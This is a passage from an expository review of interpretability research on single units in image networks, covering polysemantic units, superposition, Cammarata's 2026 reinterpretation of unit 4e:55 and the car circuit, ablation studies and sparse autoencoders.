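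All three mechanisms could produce a tuning curve with equal peaks at the two profiles. Finding out which one a network uses requires examining its connections, so the tracing in *Zoom In* is valuable despite the missing measurements.

### Do learned views cover new ones?

A union responds only to the views it combines and to views close enough to them. Suppose three units are tuned to the left profile, the frontal view and the right profile, and each responds to heads within 30° of its view. Their union misses a half profile at 45° and the back of the head. More units, or more broadly tuned ones, would cover the missing angles.

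The dog-head unit may recognise dogs in common poses largely because InceptionV1 trained on roughly a hundred thousand photographs of dogs. *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision* distinguishes this example-based invariance, which applies to objects already seen from several viewpoints, from intrinsic invariance, which lets a viewer recognise a new object after seeing it once. It calls the example-based kind computationally trivial, since any system with enough memory and training data can have it.

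The harder case is an unfamiliar dog in a pose the network has seen only in other dogs. One picture of the dog doesn't contain enough information to predict how it looks in another pose. Riesenhuber and Poggio point out in *Neural mechanisms of object recognition* that the frontal view of a new face isn't enough to predict its profile. A recogniser has to rely on how similar objects look when they turn.

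The 2015 theory predicts when this works. Shifting, enlarging or rotating a picture within its own plane changes every object in the same way, so a system can learn tolerance for these changes from any objects. Turning an object in depth changes its picture in a way that depends on its 3D shape, so tolerance for turning should transfer only between objects of similar shape. Leibo and colleagues grouped objects by how similarly their pictures changed as they turned. Faces and bodies formed large groups, but animals, chairs and vehicles split into many small ones. A union of views learned from huskies should therefore help with other long-snouted dogs, and perhaps less with pugs.

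Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing some objects from every angle helps a network recognise others from new angles, in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*. They trained networks to tell apart 50 aeroplanes, 50 cars or 50 abstract block figures. The networks saw between 10 and 40 of the objects from every angle and the rest only from a limited range of angles. The researchers then tested the networks on the rest at the angles missing from training.

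The networks recognised some of these new views, and they did better when they had seen more objects from every angle. But they improved only at orientations that amounted to rotating a familiar view within the picture plane. Convolutional networks and a vision transformer showed the same pattern.

To predict which new views a network would recognise, Cooper and colleagues combined three measures: how small the rotation from a familiar view is, how closely it resembles a rotation within the picture plane, and how similar the silhouettes are. The first two are

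A = 1 − φ/π and E = |c · e|

where φ is the angle of rotation in radians, c is the direction of the camera and e is the axis of rotation, both as vectors of length 1. For each measure, the researchers take the highest value over all familiar views.

Suppose the only familiar view of a dog is from the front. Tilting the picture by 90° gives A = 0.5 and E = 1, because the dog has rotated around the camera's line of sight. Turning the dog by 90° into profile also gives A = 0.5, but E = 0. Although both rotations are the same size, the network is more likely to recognise the tilted face than the profile.

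## Why do some units respond to seemingly unrelated things?

The dog-head unit responds to heads facing left or right, which look quite different but are both dog heads. Some other units in InceptionV1 respond strongly to things that seem to have nothing in common. Olah and colleagues call these units polysemantic, which means "having several meanings". A polysemantic unit can't be a grandmother cell for any of the things it responds to. But if those things share a property that nobody has noticed, the unit may still have a single function that researchers have mislabeled.

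### Cat faces, cat legs and car fronts

The best-known example is unit 4e:55, channel 55 of the layer mixed4e. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Olah and colleagues denied that it was responding to "some subtle shared feature". Their evidence was the unit's computed images, which contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

Other image networks have such units. Dreyer and colleagues found one in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50 that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, an example cited in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026).

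Polysemantic units make it harder to trace how a network works. In the dog-head circuit, a strong weight from the left-facing snout unit to the left-facing head unit is easy to interpret because each unit seems to stand for one thing. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them could matter for any of 25 pairs of meanings.

### A car detector spread over dog units

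Olah and colleagues also found a circuit that seemed to show polysemantic units forming. A unit in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. Its strong connections led to several units in the next layer that seemed to be mainly dog detectors, although the researchers had expected to find another car unit there.

Because the network already had a clean car unit before it mixed the car signal with other things, Olah and colleagues concluded that the mixing was "in some sense, deliberate" rather than a failure to distinguish cars from dogs. They called it superposition and suggested that it saves units for more important tasks. They argued that a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together.

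### How five things fit into four units

Suppose a layer has four units, each of which outputs 1 for a different kind of dog and 0 for the other kinds. The layer has no car unit, but a car makes all four units output 0.5. A unit in the next layer has a weight of 0.5 on each of the four, so its input is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 for a car and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for a single dog. If it fires only when its input is above 0.75, it responds to the car but not to the dog.

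| Picture | Outputs of the four dog units | Reader's sum | Does the reader fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| one dog | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | no |
| a car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| a car and a dog | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| two kinds of dog | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | yes, wrongly |

Later units can still detect the dogs. A later unit that takes only the first dog unit's output, and has the same threshold of 0.75, does not respond to a car because a car produces only 0.5. The four units therefore represent five things.

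The scheme fails when two kinds of dog appear together, because they produce the same sum as a car. This is a version of the superposition catastrophe. A car can also trigger a dog unit by mistake. If a picture of a car contains a faint trace of the first kind of dog, worth 0.3, that dog's unit rises to 0.8 and passes the threshold as if a dog were clearly visible. ImageNet classification requires only one label per picture, so such mistakes may do a classifier little harm.

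The interference shrinks with more units. If a car activates 100 dog units by 0.1 each, and the reader's weights are also 0.1 each, a car still gives 1, but a single dog gives only 0.1. Eight different dogs would have to appear at once to exceed 0.75.

A layer of that size can also represent many more things. Suppose a car activates a random 25 of the 100 units by 0.2 each, and a bus activates another random 25. A car reader with weights of 0.2 on the car's units gets 25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1 from a car. The two sets share about six units on average, so a bus gives the car reader about 0.25. In geometric terms, a layer of n units has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

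### Evidence from toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training small networks to pass many artificial features through fewer units. When many features were present at once, the networks kept only the most important ones, because storing more would have caused too much interference. But when features were rare, the networks stored more of them than they had units.

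One of these toy networks had clean and polysemantic units in the same layer, as InceptionV1 does. The theory would also explain why InceptionV1 has more polysemantic units in its later layers. Nearly every photograph contains edges, but few contain a particular kind of animal or vehicle, so the later features are rarer and easier to pack into shared units. Elhage and colleagues think superposition probably occurs in real networks too, but they are much less certain that its detailed geometry does.

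In these experiments, unlike in research on photographs, the researchers created the features and know that they are unrelated. As *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) points out, if the input features are independent random variables, we can confidently call a unit that combines them polysemantic. Cats and cars aren't independent, because both, seen from the front, have two bright round things symmetrically on either side of a centre line. The toy networks show that superposition can happen, but they don't show whether it happened in 4e:55.

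### Polysemantic units without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observed property of a unit, and superposition is one explanation for it. In superposition, a layer holds more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A unit can be polysemantic for other reasons, though many people use the two words interchangeably.

A unit may respond to unrelated things because the features don't line up with the units, even though the layer has enough units to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer without ReLU has two units, u and v. A cat makes them output 1 and 1, and a car makes them output 1 and −1. Unit u responds equally to both, so it looks polysemantic. But u + v is 2 for the cat and 0 for the car, and u − v is 0 for the cat and 2 for the car. The two features are at right angles, so a later layer can separate them perfectly. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical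 Number in Large Language Models* explains that a function such as ReLU encourages networks to line features up with units, but they don't always line up.

Polysemantic units can also form by accident. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many units as features. The random starting weights sometimes put several features close to the same unit, and noise or a penalty on activity during training can keep them there. A list of units with two labels each is not enough to demonstrate superposition, which, according to the review, requires showing that the features have overlapping directions and can be recovered. Such a list also can't show that a layer holds more features than units, because that requires counting the recoverable features.

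A network's starting values can also make its units more likely to represent a single feature. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that when every unit began with a negative bias, a large share of units came to represent one feature each, even in networks with fewer units than features. The networks were no less accurate as a result. So, at least in this simple task, having fewer units than features doesn't by itself force a network to mix features.

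### Cammarata withdraws both examples

Cammarata found the car circuit with Chris Olah in 2019. In October 2026, he wrote that he had misread both the circuit and unit 4e:55. He now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

In his new account, 4e:55 responds to V shapes. According to 雷峰网, these include a fox's pointed face, the tapering front of a car, spurting flames and the V of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress the unit. Its output can't fall below zero, so suppression is visible only in the weighted sum before the ReLU. Cammarata's team attributes the old interpretation to the search for computed images, which added whiskers and fur because ImageNet contains many animals.

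The V shape explains the foxes in the 2017 visualisations fairly well, since a fox's face is more pointed than a cat's, but it doesn't obviously explain the cat legs. A sitting cat's front legs can form a narrow V, but so can shirt collars, forked branches and many other things that nobody has reported as activating the unit.

Cammarata reinterprets the car circuit in terms of pose, arguing that the car unit feeds the supposed dog units because cars, like dogs, can face the camera. His main argument is that superposition requires a later unit that can pick out the stored combination. In the worked example, storing the car as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) makes sense only because a later unit can do this, but he reports that no later unit in InceptionV1 does. He adds that the car circuit was the only one of its kind he and Olah published, that he never saw another, and that to his knowledge nobody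 has published a second.

If there is no reader, the original explanation fails, because mixing the car with dogs would save nothing. But a reader is hard to rule out, since its job could be divided among several units or spread over two layers. 雷峰网 also describes the car signal as flowing from the pose units into later circuits that recognise cars. Those later units use the pose units as evidence for a car. They may be reading a hidden car, or using "faces the camera" as one clue among several. Which description fits better depends partly on how much the other clues contribute.

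The lack of a second example weakens the old case, because for six years researchers treated one circuit as typical without checking how common it was. It strengthens the new case less, because few people were looking for more such circuits. After 2020, many researchers stopped tracing connections between single units because they thought the units were mixed.

### Larger and smaller versions of the network

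Cammarata also trained new networks. He attributes InceptionV1's messy last layers partly to architectural flaws that made them "overflow". The improved version has the same size and training data, but its last layer is readable. This shows that a network of that size can classify ImageNet without a layer full of baffling units, though it doesn't explain what the baffling units in the original were doing.

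His experiments with network size are more informative about whether a shortage of units leads to superposition. He trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage does lead to superposition, units in the smallest networks should have responded to the strangest mixtures of things. Instead, he reports, they covered broader categories. For example, a small network might have one unit for all cars, while a larger one might have separate units for many specific kinds.

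This would make small networks more likely to have something like a general car unit, and large networks more likely to have narrow ones. Either kind of unit may be unreliable, and Cammarata's claim that people can easily interpret a unit doesn't establish the unit's hit rate or false-alarm rate.

雷峰网 describes a more extreme test on the layer that contains InceptionV1's curve detectors. Cammarata cut the layer from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No connections bypass the layer, so all information about a picture had to pass through those ten units to reach later layers. All ten were easy to interpret. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to circles.

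This result is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. In the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, packing features together helped only when the features were rare, and curves appear in almost every photograph. The theory therefore also predicts that a tiny early layer will keep a few broad, useful features and drop the rest. Cutting a late layer to ten units would be a better test, because the features there are rare enough to pack.

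### Recursive generalization

Cammarata doesn't claim that every unit has one simple meaning. He explains most of the remaining mixtures with a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit first learns one thing, then extends to similar things, and from those to others. In a language model, for example, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

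雷峰网 gives the example of a unit that first responds to fields of yellow rapeseed. It might spread to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and end up responding to broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary. Cammarata says that when he retrained the original InceptionV1 and tracked its least readable units, they too spread gradually to related things.

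Under superposition, the particular combination of things a unit responds to means very little, because the network could have combined many other sets almost equally well. Under recursive generalization, the combination reflects how the unit developed. Both explanations allow a unit to respond to two things that have no property in common. In recursive generalization, this is possible because each link in the chain can be a different kind of resemblance. A unit that developed this way may therefore still be polysemantic, even if it is "clean" in Cammarata's sense.

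His account of the two famous examples doesn't support the idea of grandmother cells either. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, it detects neither cats nor cars. If the dog units detect a pose, InceptionV1 has fewer dog detectors than researchers thought. His account makes the units easier to understand, but as detectors of shapes and poses rather than objects.

Chains of resemblance are also easy to invent afterwards. A lipstick and a wild boar's snout might count as neighbours because both are short, blunt cylinders, but with that much freedom one could probably link almost any two objects. Researchers could test this by mixing real pairs from polysemantic units with random pairs of objects and asking people to link the objects in each pair. If the random pairs produce equally convincing chains, the chains are not evidence that resemblance explains the units' responses.

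### Reactions and later work

The essay attracted wide attention. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's article “We were looking at it wrong”, reports that one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. Three others were more doubtful:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier.
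- Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at less than 0.01%. He thought that the essay would give the public an unrealistic impression of the field.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture of the field.

Potts's description is harsh, given the retrained networks, but Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. Hilton's objection is about the most capable models, so it can be right even if Cammarata is right about InceptionV1. The same is true of Nanda's view, since correcting two examples from a 2014 image classifier may change little about how researchers study current systems. Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of units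 matter.

The follow-up studies published in November 2026 examined language models, so they don't test his account of 4e:55 or the car circuit, but some of their arguments also apply to image networks. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, concedes that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic". It adds that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what we count as a single concept. "Things that face the camera and look the same on both sides" is one concept only if we allow very broad ones. The paper therefore classifies a unit mainly by which earlier units activate it and how later units use its output.

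Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what units contribute to later layers. One unit they studied is active for questions about a password-cracking program and about who wrote a Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the unit makes the model more likely to answer "John". Nobody has reported a similar shared output for unit 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, though looking for one would be an obvious next step.

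Two critical replies appeared on the forum LessWrong. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how readable units seem depends on the inputs researchers test them with. For example, if the only V-shaped objects in the pictures are cats and cars, a V detector will look like a cat-and-car unit. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units a language model needs at a time. The number grows with model size, so larger models may have more units to read at once, even if each unit is readable.

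### How to tell a shared shape from arbitrary packing

The two accounts of 4e:55 make different predictions about pictures that separate the V from the cat and the car:

| Picture | If the unit detects V shapes | If it detects cats and cars separately |
|---|---|---|
| a photograph of a V-shaped flame or folded paper | strong response | weak response |
| a cat's face, edited to be round | weaker than for a normal cat | about the same as for a normal cat |
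| the flat front of a van, without slanting lines | weaker than for a tapering car | about the same as for a tapering car |

Suppose a normal cat's face activates the unit at 10. The V account is right if the flame activates it at 8 and the round cat at 3, and the older account is right if the flame activates it at 1 and the round cat at 9. Scores of 5 for the flame and 6 for the round cat would suggest that the unit responds partly to shape and partly to cats. Neither side has proposed this, but it seems quite possible.

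A few hand-picked pictures could still mislead, so the unit's responses to ordinary photographs matter too. People who haven't seen its activations could mark V shapes, cat faces and car fronts in a large random sample. If the unit detects V shapes, the presence of a V shape should predict its activations better than the presence of a cat face or car front does. This test is demanding because photographs often contain collars, rooftops and branches, and a V detector should respond to many of them.

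The unit's connections provide separate evidence. If the unit detects a V, the same earlier units, such as detectors of slanting lines, should drive its response to both cats and cars, so switching them off should reduce both responses. If the unit combines two unrelated things, switching off the inputs for eyes and fur should reduce its response to cats but barely change its response to cars. Separate inputs alone wouldn't prove that the two things are unrelated, though, because the dog-head unit also has separate inputs for left-facing and right-facing heads.

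Comparing front and profile views of cars would distinguish between the two accounts of the car circuit. Superposition predicts that the four units in the worked example will output about 0.5 each in both views, as long as the car unit in the previous layer responds equally to both. The pose account predicts that their output will drop in profile. Some other input would then have to cancel the car unit's signal, because the car unit responds to wheels below windows, which are easy to see from the side. Researchers could look for that input in the weights.

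Switching off the supposed dog units would test whether they also help represent cars. If they do, the network should get worse at recognising cars from every angle. If the units instead represent pose, the network should get worse mainly at recognising things seen from the front, whether cars or dogs.

Training the same architecture several times from different random weights would test whether the combinations are arbitrary. Suppose each network has one cat-face unit, which acquires one extra meaning at random from 200 possibilities. We would then expect cats to be paired with cars in about one network out of 200. If the pair turned up in three networks out of ten, chance would be a very poor explanation. If every network paired cats with something different, that would count against a shared shape as the explanation, but it would fit both superposition and the accidental mixing that Lecomte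 and colleagues describe. Widening the layer could help distinguish these two, because superposition should become less common once there is room for every feature, while accidental mixtures can remain.

Researchers could test recursive generalization by following individual units through training. They could save copies of the network at regular intervals and use the early ones to predict what each unit will respond to next. A unit that responds to rapeseed should respond to other yellow or round things before it responds to broccoli. If it responds to broccoli before those things, or without ever responding to them, its responses didn't broaden through those intermediate steps.

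## Does the network use the single unit, or combinations of units?

A unit can respond to dogs without affecting how the network classifies them. Later layers may ignore it or get the same information from other units. Researchers therefore switch units off (ablation) and measure what the network can no longer do. They also compare single units with weighted combinations of units in the same layer. If random combinations are as meaningful as single units, there is little reason to expect an object to have its own unit.

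### What removing a unit can and cannot show

To ablate a unit, researchers usually fix its output at zero for every picture and test the network again without retraining it. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that fixing units at their average activation hurt performance more than fixing them at zero. One likely reason is that a selective unit is inactive for most pictures, so holding it at its average adds a weak false signal for nearly every picture.

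Even if removing a unit causes only a small loss in performance, the network may still have been using it. Suppose two units both detect dogs, and a later unit fires if either of them does. Removing one changes nothing, although the network had been using it for every dog. The later unit stops responding to dogs only when both are removed.

A large drop in accuracy after removing a unit can also be misleading. Removing an early edge detector might make the network much worse at recognizing dogs, even though the detector doesn't represent dogs. Training also adjusted the later layers with every unit in place, so removing one can disrupt calculations that have little to do with what that unit detects.

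### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues asked whether the most selective units are also the most important. They measured each unit's class selectivity with the index called CCMAS above, then removed the unit and recorded how much the network's error on new pictures rose.

In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units did less harm than removing others. Nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing selective units also did no more harm than removing others.

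Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels as the researchers removed units. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, the five that did best on new pictures lost accuracy more slowly under this ablation than the five that did worst. They concluded that networks which generalise well depend less on single units, and that highly selective units might even be harmful. They note that the result may not hold for features such as fur or wheels, because they tested selectivity only for classes.

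### A loss confined to one class

They measured damage across all classes together, which can hide a large loss in one class. If removing a unit cuts accuracy on one of 365 classes by 50 percentage points and does not affect the others, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or 0.14 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would fall by 0.05 points.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy on each class separately. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional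 layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

The worst-hit of 365 classes will usually show some loss by chance, so these maximums are probably a little too high. But the damage was not random, because removing a more selective unit reduced accuracy more on its worst-hit class, even though it did less harm to overall accuracy. A simple classifier, given a unit's selectivity for each class, correctly predicted which class would lose the most accuracy for 38% of units in networks it had not seen. So the two studies agree about overall accuracy, and the dispute was mostly about which loss to measure.

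A class rarely depends on one unit. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, the network's accuracy on that class fell by about 28 percentage points on average. Removing the top ten lowered it by over 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar mixture, in which some units matter to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units emerge in the early epochs (passes through the training data), and that removing them then does more damage than removing them later. A network may therefore rely on such units more while it is learning than afterwards.

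### Scene classifiers and picture generators

In the 2020 study that reported the aeroplane unit, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For each class, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one lowered the network's accuracy on that class in the training pictures, then tested the group removals on new pictures. The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

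| Units left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Naming all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| all but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| all but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing a class's top 20 units brought accuracy on that class down to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 cost only 3.6 points. (A news summary, *What One Neuron Knows*, wrongly reports a fall of 53%, not a fall to 53%.)

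Twenty units are about 4% of the layer, so the code for scenes looks sparse. None of the four best units is a ski-resort unit, and the units that best matched a concept tended to be important to many classes. This may help explain why class selectivity was a poor guide to overall importance. A snow unit, for example, helps with several kinds of scene but isn't especially selective for any of them.

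The ski-resort test measured only scene recognition, so it doesn't show whether snow itself depends on one unit. An image generator allows a more direct test because the objects appear in its output. In a network that draws churches, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Other objects stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. *What One Neuron Knows* credits this effect to a single unit, but the researchers removed 20. Nearly half of the tree area remained even then, so no single unit can have been the network's only means of drawing trees.

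Switching units on had a similar result. When Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at a spot on a building, the generator added a door whose size and style suited the building. When they did the same at a spot inside a tree, it added nothing. So whether a door appears depends on what other units represent at that spot, as well as on the 20 door units.

### Training a network to have fewer selective units

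Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that ablation only tests a network that has already learned to rely on its units. It can't reveal whether the network needed selective units in the first place. They therefore made selectivity part of the training objective:

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

Training minimizes the loss, so a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. They trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on a reduced version of ImageNet. With α at zero, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%. Setting α to −1 lowered selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with α at zero. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every setting they tried, to about 25% at an α of 5. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10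 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell twentyfold.

Most units in a network with class selectivity this low can't be clean detectors of dogs, or of any other feature that many classes share but that is confined to a minority of them. On ImageNet, a perfect dog unit that outputs 1 for all 120 breeds and 0 for everything else would have a class selectivity of about 0.79 for any one breed. At 0.12, a unit's average activation for its best class is only about 1.3 times its average for the others.

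Selectivity might also have moved from single units to combinations of units, where the penalty doesn't apply. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity and found that these also became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about as selective as before. Some of the class information in those two layers may therefore have moved rather than disappeared.

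These experiments show that an image classifier can work well without selective units. But an ordinary network may still use the ones it has, and the losses for bedrooms and waterfalls suggest that it does.

### Units compared with random directions

The other test starts from the fact that a unit is only one direction among many. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the pictures that score highest on a direction v:

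x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), v⟩

Here φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for picture x, and the angle brackets denote the sum of those activations weighted by v. Szegedy and colleagues compared single units to random directions, both in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet. The pictures that scored highest on a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those that most activated a unit. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

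They judged this by eye from a handful of top pictures, which is a weak test. A trained layer tends to give similar pictures similar activations, so the pictures furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another, whether or not the network uses that direction.

The original network dissection paper used a stricter comparison, based on how well a unit's active areas match labelled regions. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, so that each rotated "unit" was a weighted mixture of all 256 original ones. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. With partial rotations, the number of matches fell as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues later found a significant drop in two further AlexNets, one of them trained on ImageNet.

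The rotation loses no information. If f is the network up to this layer and g is the rest, then

g(Qᵀ(Q f(x))) = g(f(x))

because Qᵀ undoes the rotation. A network with the rotated layer, followed by a step that undoes the rotation, would classify every picture exactly as before. Readable units are therefore not an automatic result of classifying well.

Zhou and colleagues' 2018 ablation study combined the two tests by removing rotated directions instead of units. Removing a unit hurt its worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. This is better evidence than the matches alone because it tests what the network uses. It also answers part of the worry about chance, since choosing the worst-hit class inflates the measured effect for random directions in the same way as for units.

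Units are thus special compared with random directions, but this comparison is a weak test because a random direction mixes hundreds of units with arbitrary weights. A well-chosen combination of a few units might still represent an object better than any single unit.

### Why a network might favour its units

Single units probably get their special status from the non-linear function between layers. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it treats the directions of single units differently from all others. If two units have weighted sums of 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45°, the sums become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the result depends on the directions along which ReLU is applied.

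This favors features that line up with units during training. ReLU can cut off negative evidence for dogs without affecting other features if that evidence lies along one unit, but not if it is spread over several units that also carry other features.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested the explanation by changing the directions along which the non-linear function acts. He trained small autoencoders and counted how many of a layer's activation patterns pointed close to each direction. The patterns did not cluster before training, but afterward they clustered around the new directions, or their opposites, and not around the units. He left out the non-linear function just before the layer he measured, so it could not have produced the clusters by squashing the numbers. The experiment is good evidence that units matter because the function is applied to them, at least in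 small networks.

Bird also reports "grandmother neurons" along these directions. One has positive values for frogs, horses and deer and negative values for ships and aeroplanes, which he interprets as woodland versus sea and sky. Another seems to respond to eyes, possibly including car headlights. He picked these examples by hand and calls the findings preliminary. Neither example is a grandmother cell by the definition used here, because each responds to several categories.

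### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that Bozoukov trained on InceptionV1, searches for well-chosen combinations automatically. It learns from the activations of one layer of the original network, which stays fixed. For each picture it does the following:

1. Take the layer's d activations as a list of numbers, v, and subtract a learned constant from each.
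2. Compare the result with each item in a dictionary of directions, which gives one score per item. The dictionary often has several times as many items as the layer has units.
3. Keep only the positive scores, or only the K highest, and set the rest to zero.
4. Rebuild the layer's activations by adding up the directions of the active items, each multiplied by its score, and restore the constants.

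Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce

‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where v̂ is the rebuilt list, zᵢ is the score of item i, and λ sets the price of using many items. Versions that keep the K highest scores don't need the second term. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the pictures show.

Suppose a layer has two units, whose outputs can be negative, and represents three objects by directions 120° apart. Suppose also that the dictionary has learned one item for each direction.

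| Picture | Outputs of the two units | Scores (dog, car, cup) | Active item |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | dog |
| car | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | car |
| cup | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | cup |

Neither unit would make sense on its own, because the first responds the same way to cars and cups, and the second responds to them in opposite ways. The items separate all three objects. If a dog and a car appear together, the units output 0.5 and 0.87, and the dog and car items each score 0.5. The autoencoder picks the right items but reconstructs the activations at half their strength.

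### Are the items more selective than the units?

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the method to the network's early layers. The dictionary contained detectors for curves that no single unit detected, which filled gaps in the known family of curve units. So even in the best-studied family of units, some detectors seem to exist only as combinations of units. The dictionary also split some polysemantic units into clearer parts.

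*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares dictionary items with units in CLIP's image network. It scores each unit or item by the average similarity of pairs of pictures, as measured by another network, with more weight on pairs in which both pictures activate it strongly. When the dictionary had as many items as the layer had units, about 90% of the items scored higher than the units did. The best unit scored 0.01 in each layer tested, compared with 0.57 to 0.86 for the best item. With 64 times as many items as units, the best item scored 1.00.

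People's judgements support the score. In 1,000 questions, volunteers saw the top 16 pictures for each of two units or items and chose the more focused set. Their choices matched the score 79% of the time, and 93.5% when the two scores were furthest apart.

But the gap between 0.01 and 0.57 probably exaggerates the difference, because the method rescales activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The original units in these layers can output any number, so an average picture gets a middling weight and nearly every pair of pictures counts towards the score. An item is exactly zero for most pictures, so those pictures drop out of the average. An original unit could therefore get a low score even if its top pictures were very coherent.

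These units are also a weak baseline for comparison. Most of the layers tested hold running totals that the transformer's blocks add to, and no function such as ReLU acts on those totals one unit at a time. By Bird's account, there is little reason for features to line up with such units. The result therefore provides little evidence about a dog-head unit in InceptionV1, which does pass through a ReLU.

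The clearer items also miss some of the variation in the layer's activations. The autoencoder accounted for 31.3% of that variation when it could use only one item per picture, 66.8% with 20 items, and 74.9% with 50. The main experiments used 20 items, so the dictionary misses about a third of the variation, which may include some of what the network uses.

The same study tested whether dictionary items affect behaviour. It inserted a dictionary between CLIP and a language model that describes pictures, then forced up the score of an item whose top pictures showed pencils. When asked for a love poem, the model wrote more and more about pencils as the score rose. Forcing a laptop item's score to a negative value made the model leave the laptop out of its description. Later layers can evidently use the items' directions, although such extreme scores may never occur with real pictures.

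*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features* measures how similar a dictionary item's pictures are, but not how many pictures of the object the item misses. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares items with attributes that people have marked in pictures. It allows a group of items to stand for one attribute, and checks whether those items respond as expected when the attribute changes. If a concept needs such a group, the dictionary has no single item for it, and the question of whether the network uses single units or combinations applies to items too.

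Another approach is to make the network itself sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few units can be active at a time. A second model described each of 100 units, then used the description to predict which of 20 texts would activate the unit. It was right 86.6% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. That was 43% better than for an ordinary network with similar performance, which implies a score of about 61% for the ordinary network. The readable elements here are units of the network itself, so they could at least be candidates for grandmother cells.

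### Readable items that nobody trained

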